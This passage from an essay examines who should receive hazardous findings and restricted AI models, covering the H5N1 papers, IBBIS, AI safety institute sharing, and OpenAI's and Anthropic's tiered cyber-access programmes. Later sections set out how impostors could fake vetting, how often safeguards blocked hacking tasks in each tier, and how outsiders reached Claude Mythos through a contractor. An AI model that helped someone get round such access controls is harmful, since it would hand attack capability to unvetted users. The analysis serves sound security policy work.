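The norm would be most useful as a question the researcher asks a colleague before sharing anything, such as "Would you keep this quiet even if you decided I was worrying about nothing?" A colleague who says no has given an honest and useful answer. If the researcher describes the method before asking, her colleague learns it without having agreed to keep it quiet.

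### Sharing between organisations

A secret becomes harder to control once a second organisation has it, because that organisation has its own staff, laws and allies. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, regularly face this problem. The British and American institutes can examine unreleased models because the leading companies let them. In 2024 both institutes, which have since changed their names, joined an international network whose members promised to share research and test results "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, tried to work out what is appropriate to share.

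Sharing would save other institutes from repeating work. It would also help countries agree on how to test models, so that companies wouldn't face conflicting demands or move to wherever the standards were weakest. And it would reassure countries that have no leading AI company but could still suffer from an accident in a country that has one.

The main danger to the institutes is losing the companies' trust. If the British institute passed a developer's secrets to a dozen other governments, the developer might tell it less next time. Where no law compels disclosure, the institute would have little recourse, and it may not know enough to ask the right questions. Leaks could also help attackers directly. Testers often have to find ways to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, and a criminal could use the same methods. Even a test result alone can point an attacker towards a line of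 research that had looked unpromising.

Thurnherr suggests asking two questions about any item worth sharing: does it contain a company's sensitive property, and would a leak help someone build more powerful AI or threaten national security? If both answers are no, the institute should share it with the network. If either is yes, the institute should withhold it from the network but might give it to a close ally. Unclear cases need individual judgment.

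| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for testing and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident; lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Early research results; forecasts of what future models will do; detailed testing methods; results from tests before release, once the model is out |
| Don't share with the whole network | The same test results while the model is still unreleased; access to unreleased models; model weights; detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

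The same test results move from the last row to the middle row when the developer releases the model. An institute that can't share a result today could therefore promise to reconsider on a fixed date.

Thurnherr acknowledges that these categories are broad and the answers temporary. For example, if Britain or the United States compelled companies to hand over information, their institutes could worry less about annoying those companies. Until then, an institute could ask the company's permission before passing anything on. Intelligence services commonly follow a similar rule and let the service that supplied a report decide who else may see it. This would protect the companies' trust, but it would also let a company block bad news about its own model.

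The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, handles sharing between rival companies. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to break in, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The recipients are agreed in advance, so a company that discovers a new way around its safeguards doesn't have to vet its competitors during an emergency.

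The agreement will probably work better for threats than for dangerous new abilities, although the abilities may matter more to the public. When a criminal group attacks one developer, it will probably try the others, so a warning helps everyone and does the sender little harm. But a company that reports a dangerous new ability also shows its rivals how far its research has got. A developer outside the Forum might use the same safeguards as the members and never get their warnings.

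### Why two bird flu papers appeared in full

Companies and institutes can at least identify the organisations they want to share with. The best-known attempt to restrict a scientific paper to selected readers failed largely because nobody could say who the readers should be or who would choose them.

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. A strain that did could cause a terrible pandemic. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

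After White House security staff raised concerns, the US health department asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice, as Ehrlich recounts in *H5N1* (2014). In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that the board's chair said it didn't want to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them. For example, flu laboratories might use the mutations to spot a dangerous strain in birds.

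But the board could only give advice and had no legal authority over the papers, as Epstein explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies* (2025). Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that the journals agreed in principle to cut the details if the US government created a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them. So the government would have had to choose the readers or appoint someone else to do it.

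The US government had no system for sharing the bird flu studies with only a few people. John Steinbruner, an arms control scholar, had studied a similar scenario with colleagues about five years earlier and realised that the government would need one, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. One proposal, in *The fight over flu*, was to give the job to an international group of experts, ideally under the World Health Organization (WHO), which already oversaw research on smallpox. The group would approve each reader, show the papers only on screen, and keep an electronic record of who had read them and what they did with the information. The record would have helped investigators trace a leak, although a reader could still have remembered or photographed a short list of mutations.

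Export controls made selective sharing harder. They restrict what people may send abroad, including technical information, but generally exempt openly published research. Withholding the details for security reasons would have made the controls apply. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* concluded that these laws would have made it impossible to share the withheld data. Ehrlich adds that the Dutch government invoked European export rules before the board reviewed the revised papers. Trying to limit the details to people who needed them could therefore have kept many of those people from getting them.

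There were diplomatic obstacles too. Countries where H5N1 was killing people had supplied virus samples to foreign laboratories, and Fouchier's team had started with a strain from Indonesia. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries that provide flu viruses can expect a share of the benefits. Within ten days of the board's advice, the WHO warned that the new research could undermine that agreement, according to the National Academies' list of official statements. If an American official had refused to show Indonesian scientists the results, Indonesia's government would have had a good reason to stop sending samples.

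The number of legitimate readers also made the finding hard to protect, since the WHO's flu network included about 140 national centres. If each centre had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 76 per cent. Sharing it with far fewer centres would have reduced this risk but left out many of the laboratories most likely to see a dangerous strain first.

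In February 2012 the WHO brought 22 experts and officials together in Geneva. They preferred full publication at a later date, the Los Angeles Times reported in *WHO on bird flu research* (2012). The US government then asked the board to look at revised papers with more information about how easily the viruses spread. At the end of March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The health secretary agreed on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

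The board's members concluded that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed, but Ken Berns, a member, gave another reason for their decision in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said the board had found that redaction couldn't work, because there was no good international way to send the details to those who needed them and no agency would take on the job. CTV News reported that, according to one member, the board would have preferred to stand by its advice to withhold the details. A member also complained that officials had stacked the deck, according to a headline listed by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. These remarks suggest, but don't prove, that the board might have voted differently if a workable system had existed. Although the vote is therefore only weak evidence that the papers were safe to publish, it is fairly strong evidence that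 a board can't create a system for vetting readers while two finished papers are waiting.

Delay had also weakened the case for secrecy, because Fouchier had already announced at a conference that the experiment worked, so other scientists knew it was possible. Ehrlich argues that funders should have looked for biosecurity problems long before the results were ready to publish. She proposes a permanent presidential commission that would, among other things, advise on restricted access, but leaves open whether its advice should be binding.

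American policy moved towards earlier decisions with a 2013 framework that required the health department to review certain H5N1 experiments before funding them. Epstein notes that one condition for funding was that researchers expected to share the results broadly. If the results would be too dangerous to publish, the government would normally refuse to fund the experiment. This avoids the need to choose readers, but it doesn't cover privately funded work, and it doesn't help when an apparently harmless experiment unexpectedly produces a dangerous result.

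### A system that was ready in time

A team at Microsoft and other organisations had such a surprise with AI-designed proteins, and arranged restricted sharing before publishing. DNA suppliers compare customers' orders with genes from known pathogens and toxins. AI design tools can propose a protein that should fold into the same shape as a toxin but has a different sequence, so screening software may not recognise the DNA that encodes it.

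For *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to design tens of thousands of variants of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA through four screening tools. The tools missed many of the variants. The team told the toolmakers and US officials about the problem before making it public, and worked with the toolmakers on fixes. Afterwards the tools caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team made none of these proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

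The published paper describes the weakness and the overall results. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive sequences and software, sorted into tiers by how much harm they could do. People who want them must give their identity, affiliation and intended use. Biosecurity experts at IBBIS then assess whether the applicant and the purpose are legitimate. Successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they use the material and forbids them to share it. IBBIS can release material that stops being dangerous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. An endowment pays for the storage and reviews, so the scheme doesn't depend on an agency volunteering for the work.

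| | H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | AI-designed proteins, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What only selected readers would get | The mutations and methods | The designed sequences and some software |
| Who needed it most | Flu laboratories and health officials around the world | A fairly small group that builds or studies screening tools |
| Who would choose the readers | Nobody agreed to | IBBIS |
| When the system was ready | Never | By publication |
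| What happened | Both journals published in full | *Science* published the main results, and applicants can request the rest |

Wittmann and colleagues had an easier problem than the one in 2012. Most people who rely on DNA screening need the repaired software but not the variants it used to miss, so withholding the variants harms few of them. The mutations withheld in 2012, by contrast, were what a laboratory would have looked for in samples from birds. Wittmann and colleagues had also finished most of the repairs before they disclosed the weakness publicly.

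The protection is limited, because others can obtain similar design tools. A skilled biologist who reads the paper could make new variants without asking IBBIS, although it would take her time and she wouldn't know which ones had got past the screening. IBBIS also isn't an entirely disinterested custodian, because it develops its own free screening tool and one of its staff was an author of the paper. That background gives it the expertise to judge requests, but an applicant with a competing tool might prefer someone else to decide.

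The scheme began when the paper was published in October 2025, and its design is much better documented than its use. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has turned away, how long decisions took, and whether anyone has broken the agreement. IBBIS could report those numbers without naming applicants. If only a handful of people had the data, even a first year without leaks would be weak evidence that the scheme prevents them.

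### Grading data before a model learns from it

IBBIS controls access to the results of one study. In 2026 researchers proposed in *Science* a similar grading for the biological data used to train AI models. Their "Biosecurity Data Levels" resemble the levels that laboratories use for handling germs. Most biological data would stay open to everyone. The strictest levels would cover a small share of new data, such as measurements of which mutations make a dangerous virus spread more easily. Only approved researchers could use this data, and they would have to do so in secure computing systems.

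Some developers already leave dangerous data out of training. The makers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, which made the model worse at predicting how those viruses behave. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, and other researchers restored some of the missing ability by doing so with public virus sequences. Leaving data out of an open model therefore protects little if anyone can download the same data. Graded access would address this weakness for data that scientists have yet to produce, but not for data they have already published.

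Secure computing systems also solve part of the problem of trusting recipients, since an approved researcher can analyse the data without taking a copy. They work less well if she trains a model there and wants to take it with her, because the model may have learned the patterns that the rules were meant to protect. Somebody therefore has to review the finished model as well. The proposal also shifts much of the burden onto virologists in poorer countries, who may lack the institutional backing to qualify for access, even though they may be the first to face the next outbreak.

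### Does secrecy protect bad reasoning?

Secrecy can unintentionally shut out newcomers. Under Conjecture's policy, "private" findings can go to loosely defined groups of AI safety researchers. A student who knows nobody in those groups can't ask for a finding she has never heard of, and she may spend a year rediscovering it. Conjecture recognises in the policy how much researchers lose by not talking, and describes nearly all ideas as "brain food", valuable because they feed other people's thinking.

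Publishing a description of what is withheld would help newcomers request it. Anyone who reads the *Science* paper knows that IBBIS holds the data and how to apply for it, so that scheme is much more open to strangers than a circle of friends is. But as Bostrom pointed out, visible secrecy shows an adversary where to look. When just knowing that a finding exists is hazardous, as with a way to make training five times faster, even the description may reveal too much, and newcomers then depend on someone inside to notice them.

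Secrecy also means that few people can correct a mistaken belief that a method works or is dangerous. Conjecture's policy gives five examples of presumed hazards but no way to decide what else counts, and commenters complained that this left the real decisions to the project leaders and the coordinator. These people may have mixed motives, because a method that speeds up training is commercially valuable. A company that calls such a method hazardous and keeps it secret protects both the world and its own lead, and outsiders can't tell which it cares about more.

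The usual reply is that a few good critics can find most of the serious mistakes. Suppose each reader independently has a 20 per cent chance of spotting a serious mistake and a 1 per cent chance of leaking the finding. These invented figures show how the chance that someone spots the mistake and the chance that someone leaks the finding both grow as more people read it.

| Readers | Chance that someone spots the mistake | Chance that someone leaks |
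|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 3% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 26% |

Increasing the number of readers from three to ten improves the checking a lot, but a further increase to 30 improves it only a little and adds 16 percentage points to the chance of a leak. On these numbers, a researcher with a hazardous finding should stop at about ten readers unless a missed mistake would be catastrophic.

The reply is weakest in assuming that these people judge independently. People whom a project leader already trusts have often read the same papers and worked in the same places, so ten of them may share one blind spot. The researcher would do better to include someone who knows the subject but disagrees with her about AI risk, after getting that person's promise of confidentiality. Conjecture's requirement to consult outsiders before publication could serve this purpose, but it applies only when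 the company wants to release something, so no outsider has to review a decision to keep a finding secret.

The bird flu board's experience shows how hard it is to scrutinise confidential deliberations. Its members and working group spent hundreds of hours on the papers, and Ehrlich describes how outsiders who probably hadn't read them criticised the board while leaks, some inaccurate, circulated. The members couldn't respond without breaking confidentiality. The board then reversed its advice after hearing from foreign governments and flu researchers and seeing new data. Critics of secrecy can argue that wider discussion corrected an error, though its defenders can reply that the flu researchers had an interest in publishing and that six members still opposed releasing Fouchier's paper.

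Thurnherr warns that institutes that share everything may all adopt the same methods and make the same mistakes, while separate groups that duplicate each other's work can catch errors. But they can do so only if they eventually compare results, which permanent secrecy prevents.

When the researcher with the faster training method first restricts it, she could therefore write down why she thinks it is dangerous and what would change her mind. She might commit to reconsidering the restriction after a year, or when another group publishes something similar. Someone outside her company could then hold her to that commitment.

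## How do AI companies choose who gets restricted models?

An AI company with a dangerous model has to decide who gets access and how much the model should do for each user. A researcher can choose ten readers for a dangerous finding by hand, but a company may have thousands of applicants, most of them strangers, and those it admits will keep sending the model requests for months.

AI companies can't judge requests alone, because an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "Find vulnerabilities in my code". A model that always answers this request helps attackers, but always refusing it makes it harder for defenders to find and fix flaws. Many professional defenders were running into frequent refusals by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

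The companies therefore let the answer depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user who wants a working attack on a published flaw in a website toolkit, to check that a fix works. The public version of GPT-5.5 refuses or offers something milder, such as a scanner that detects vulnerable versions. For a vetted user, the same model writes the attack. It refuses to run the attack on a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group, will run it. The request doesn't prove that the user has permission to attack that website, so OpenAI is relying on what it already knows about the user.

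### Three ways to favour defenders

Differential access means deliberately giving defenders more of a model's hacking ability than attackers can get. A developer has three broad options.

| Option | When it makes sense | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The abilities are modest, or open-weight models already have them | Opens the model to everyone and helps important defenders adopt it | Little control over misuse |
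| Manage access | The abilities are risky but many defenders need them | Creates tiers, with stricter checks for the higher ones | Slow and complicated, and easier for rich organisations to get through |
| Deny by default | The abilities would let a small gang attack like a state | Admits a few defenders, or runs the model on their behalf | Leaves everyone else unprepared if attackers get something similar |

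The developer first measures what the model can do. One scale runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-funded state. A model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at gathering intelligence and 5 at finding flaws scores 5 overall. The developer then sets a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used free software, and looks for the defenders who could best achieve it.

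It compares those defenders on maturity, which is how skilfully and securely they could use the model, and criticality, which is how much harm a successful attack on them would do. In the earlier rule for adding a recipient, maturity lowers *p*, the chance of a leak, and criticality raises *B*, the benefit. The maker of a phone operating system scores high on both. A water company may be critical but have nobody who can use the model safely, so the developer might do better to give access to a security firm that protects many water companies, or to test the water company's systems itself.

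This reasoning provides no way to weigh maturity against criticality, so two sensible developers can apply it and admit different people. In April 2026, OpenAI let thousands of people qualify by proving who they were, while Anthropic picked about 50 organisations whose software mattered most.

### OpenAI began with identity

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February. Individuals could get fewer refusals by passing an automated identity check, and researchers or teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

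In April OpenAI opened the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Users in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to analyse finished programs without seeing their source code. Early participants included Goldman Sachs, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The UK's AISI and its American counterpart also got the model so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

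OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises "clear, objective criteria" for admission. These include know-your-customer checks, in which a company verifies a customer's identity and purpose, as banks do. OpenAI hopes to automate these checks over time. Fixed criteria speed up decisions and give staff less room to favour people they know, but impostors can use them to work out what to prepare.

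The criteria are less objective than that promise suggests. The factors OpenAI listed in June include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity community, and OpenAI was still using the list in late November. An identity check can't establish that ability, so someone has to judge it. The factor is defensible because it is a way of estimating *B*, but applicants can't predict how OpenAI will apply it.

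OpenAI also warned in April that it might limit the permissive models for customers with zero data retention. It was especially worried about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may not be able to see who is using them or why.

In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and advanced research. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models carried out a set of advanced requests, such as getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of these requests for the public and 2 per cent with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent.

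Blue made so little difference because it removes only the filters around the model, which is still trained to refuse the riskiest requests. An attacker who wants help with those requests would get nearly all the benefit from access to Red, so OpenAI's checks matter most there.

OpenAI has since moved its strongest models further up the tiers. It delayed GPT-6 Astra in August because of the hacking abilities it found in testing, then released it with safeguards that Blue alone doesn't loosen. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected Red customers. OpenAI rates that model "Critical" for cybersecurity, up from "High" for its predecessor, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports. By late November OpenAI had these rules:

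| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

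Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Their complaint is fair for any task that an open-weight model does about as well as Astra. Refusing that task to a vetted defender protects almost nobody, because *s*, the chance that attackers couldn't get the same help elsewhere, is close to zero. OpenAI's caution makes more sense for attacks that only the best closed models can carry out.

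### Anthropic began with the damage an attack would do

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic at first denied access to Claude Mythos Preview by default. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software, among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model to make price less of an obstacle.

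In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said they shared one feature, that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

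Potential damage is a good measure of *B* but not of *p*. A company whose software runs on a billion phones may still have careless staff, and it is a tempting target for thieves. Anthropic therefore made each new partner meet security requirements before getting access, but its announcement doesn't list those requirements. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026) notes that Anthropic didn't name the new partners either. Outsiders can't check whether it applied its own test consistently.

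A second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, let security professionals apply for fewer blocks on Anthropic's less powerful models. On 6 October Anthropic merged it with Glasswing into a programme with three tiers, all of which include its Mythos models. The public models still block most security work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). By December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* described the tiers as follows.

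| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks, and writing the tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Most users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
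| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are running late | None |

Anthropic and the US government together review applicants for the top tier. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into that tier without asking them to qualify again for the models they already used.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of how much each access tier allows. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. Without approved access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

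ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time without any safeguards. That is almost exactly the rate with Red Team Access, the middle tier. On this test, then, the safeguards did almost nothing to hold back someone in that tier, so Anthropic depends on choosing the right people and on noticing if it hasn't. The tier still blocks some uses, such as deploying ransomware, but the test didn't show those blocks at work.

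An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons the company may refuse an organisation: its main business is not defence, Anthropic cannot confirm who it is, somebody might divert the model's abilities, or a government might compel it to provide access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence services or police, because those customers could repurpose what they receive. These reasons cover motives and outside pressure. Anthropic handles security through a list of required controls and asks for proof of competence mainly in the Red Team tier, so its rules touch on all four questions to ask about a recipient.

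Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't extend to biology. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in every tier, so a hospital whose network team has Specialized Access can't use it to get past a block on virus research. This applies the need-to-know principle to a model's abilities as well as to information. The tiers would also be hard to copy for biology, because a security tester can show that a system's owner has agreed to an attack, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a virus might infect. The owner can also usually repair the flaws a tester finds far faster than anyone could develop a vaccine.

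### A two-person firm applies to both

Suppose two programmers run a small firm that maintains a free library for opening image files. Millions of phones and hospital computers use the library, but most of their owners have never heard of it.

In April the firm would have had a better chance with OpenAI, where each programmer could have proved their identity and started work with fewer refusals. Anthropic's test of potential damage also favoured the firm, but Anthropic had to notice it first. Organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Two busy programmers would have struggled to do the same.

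By December, Anthropic's offer looks better. The firm can apply for Defense Access by submitting its legal name, address and registration number, a description of its work and proof of identity. If Anthropic approves the application, the firm can use the latest Mythos model with some of the blocks lifted. OpenAI would probably put the firm in Daybreak Blue, where GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer requests but GPT-6 Astra has the same safeguards as for the public.

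Neither company makes it easy for the firm to get a higher level of access. As a business, it can apply for Daybreak Red, which neither programmer could do as an individual. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks an in-house team for its name, its leader's name and evidence such as an independent security audit or a bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. The firm's two programmers write code all day and have no such team. If a Defense Access block stops them from proving that a flaw is dangerous, they may have to ask a larger organisation to prove it.

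They may not need the model. In October Anthropic (2026) introduced a free service that regularly scans open-source projects with its strongest models, and OpenAI said in April that its own free scanning had reached more than 1,000 projects. The firm would get the results without having to protect an account that a thief could use to attack other people's software. The pump maker might have accepted the same arrangement, which is easier here because the code is already public. But two people would still have to repair a long list of flaws.

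### What would an impostor have to fake?

Anthropic may ask an individual for a physical identity document and a live selfie. This takes an honest applicant a few minutes, but a criminal who uses his own passport gives up his anonymity, which matters far more to him than the time. Identity is therefore a useful sign by the test from signalling theory. The check fails when the criminal pays someone with a clean record to apply, or lives where the police won't pursue him. It is weakest against an intelligence service, because its government can issue a genuine passport in a false name.

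Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device. The key makes an honest user's account much harder to steal, but it doesn't stop an impostor who buys his own key.

Anthropic accepts several kinds of evidence from security testing firms applying for Red Team Access. A well-established firm can cite an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw listed in the public catalogue of software flaws. Such a credit is strong evidence of skill, but only weak evidence of motive, because a criminal could report one flaw and keep others secret.

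A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference, contract or test report with the confidential parts blacked out. An impostor could assemble all of this in about a year. The test report is the weakest item, because the blacked-out parts are often what a reviewer would need to confirm the job was real. The client reference could come from a second shell company.

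Anthropic reduces this risk by asking for links it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory. It says a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It could also call one of the firm's clients, just as the developer could call a hospital that uses the pump maker's pumps.

Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. This is fair to a defender who filled in the form badly, but it also helps impostors. If a false application had a 5 per cent chance of success each time, an impostor who applied ten times would have about a 40 per cent chance of being accepted at least once. The chance should be lower if Anthropic compares each application with earlier ones and recognises people who reapply under another company's name.

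### What happens after admission

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit what approved users can do with their access. OpenAI forbids customers to resell it or build it into products for others, except through a separate partner programme. Anthropic must approve each service a security firm offers with the model. At first it allowed only services in which the firm's staff use the model and the customer gets the finished work. It has since begun accepting applications for products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw answers. These rules keep the number of people with direct access close to the number the companies vetted.

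The companies can enforce some of their conditions automatically. Anthropic's system counts the users in its upper tiers and suspends an organisation's access if there are too many. OpenAI keeps the looser settings off until an administrator and the user turn them on, and by default it accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

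Other conditions depend on the customer's word. Red Team applicants must attest that they run background checks on staff, but Anthropic doesn't say that it sees the results. It therefore trusts each organisation to vet its own people, up to 75 of whom may be able to use a model that blocks almost none of their requests.

Anthropic keeps records of use so that it can look for misuse, and can withdraw access at any time. It exempts organisations from this record-keeping if they already had permission to use its strongest models with zero data retention, and plans to let eligible customers store the records on systems they control. OpenAI treats zero data retention separately, so approval for Daybreak doesn't include it. If a customer is exempt, the first check has to be much better, because the company is less likely to discover a mistake later.

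### Has selective access helped?

The best evidence of benefit is the number of flaws that recipients have found. In June, Anthropic reported more than 10,000 serious flaws. It later reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities that partners found between April and July, plus 5,500 that its own scans of open-source software had found by October. More than 33,000 of these were serious.

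Anthropic says this is probably an undercount, because the figures come from only 33 reports by some of its partners. The true total is likely higher, but the figures can't be reliably scaled up to all 200 or so partners, because those with thousands of flaws to report may have been more likely to answer the survey. Partners also graded their findings differently, so a flaw that one rated "serious" may have been rated "moderate" by another.

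Finding flaws is also only part of defence. In October Anthropic said that Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A better measure would be how many flaws partners repaired before attackers exploited them, compared with similar organisations that had no access. The two waves of partners offer a rough comparison, because the June group went without Mythos for about two months while the April group had it. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose the April group partly for its importance.

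OpenAI's most striking figures come from its own staff, who used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, the free operating system that most internet servers run on. Outsiders have verified little of this so far. Even if the figures are correct, they show what the model can do when OpenAI's staff use it and don't show whether the company picks good recipients. OpenAI also quotes the technology chief of a partner, SpecterOps, who says the previous model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't solved in weeks. That is closer to the right kind of evidence, but OpenAI chose which partner to quote.

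None of these numbers measures how well the companies choose partners. If one of Anthropic's 200 partners were secretly passing attacks to a foreign intelligence service, the count of flaws would be the same. The count also leaves out thefts of access, such as the unauthorised use of Mythos. As with IBBIS, outsiders can't judge the companies' choices without figures for applications, refusals and removals. The companies could also hire investigators to apply as fake security firms, as GAO did with radioactive material, and report how many were accepted.

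### Picking winners

Security companies compete partly on finding flaws first, so a company with Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber has an advantage over a rival without it. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI the industry's "kingmakers" and points out that selective access lets them look responsible while making money from their strongest models. Both were considering going public at the time.

Access to restricted models has already become a selling point. One security vendor quoted by SecurityBrief tells customers that its verified access to Claude lets its teams study attacks as deeply as an adversary would. OpenAI's partner programme goes further by letting approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build OpenAI's security abilities into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. A start-up without approval has to compete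 using weaker tools, even if its product is better.

Commercial interests may also have influenced Anthropic's choice of the first Glasswing partners. They included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. But these three also run much of the world's computing, so Anthropic would probably have chosen them even if it cared only about preventing damage. The choice of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks is harder to assess, because they are security vendors with many competitors, and Anthropic hasn't explained why it chose them over the others.

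OpenAI aims to admit as many legitimate defenders as possible under rules that apply to everyone. Fouad Matin, a security researcher at the company, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. The lower tier fits that principle fairly well, but the November release of GPT-6 Cyber doesn't, because it went to selected customers, some of whom compete with companies that had to wait.

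Anthropic responds that narrow access was temporary. In June it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and four months later it opened applications to individuals. Even so, a security vendor that had Mythos from April had six months to improve its products and win customers before a rival could apply.

Admitting more vendors would reduce the favouritism but increase the chance of a leak, as the earlier arithmetic shows, so some vendors will always have to wait for the most dangerous models. Publishing the names of vendors admitted early would expose some bias, but it would also give thieves a list of targets. An outside auditor could instead compare accepted and rejected applications confidentially and report whether competing vendors with similar records got the same decision.

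## What has gone wrong when recipients were trusted?

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners carefully, but Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a handful of outsiders had also been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it, and that they had got in through a contractor. People and institutions trusted with nuclear secrets, software flaws and model weights have failed in similar ways and in different ones, and a check that stops one kind of failure often doesn't stop another.

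### Access through a contractor

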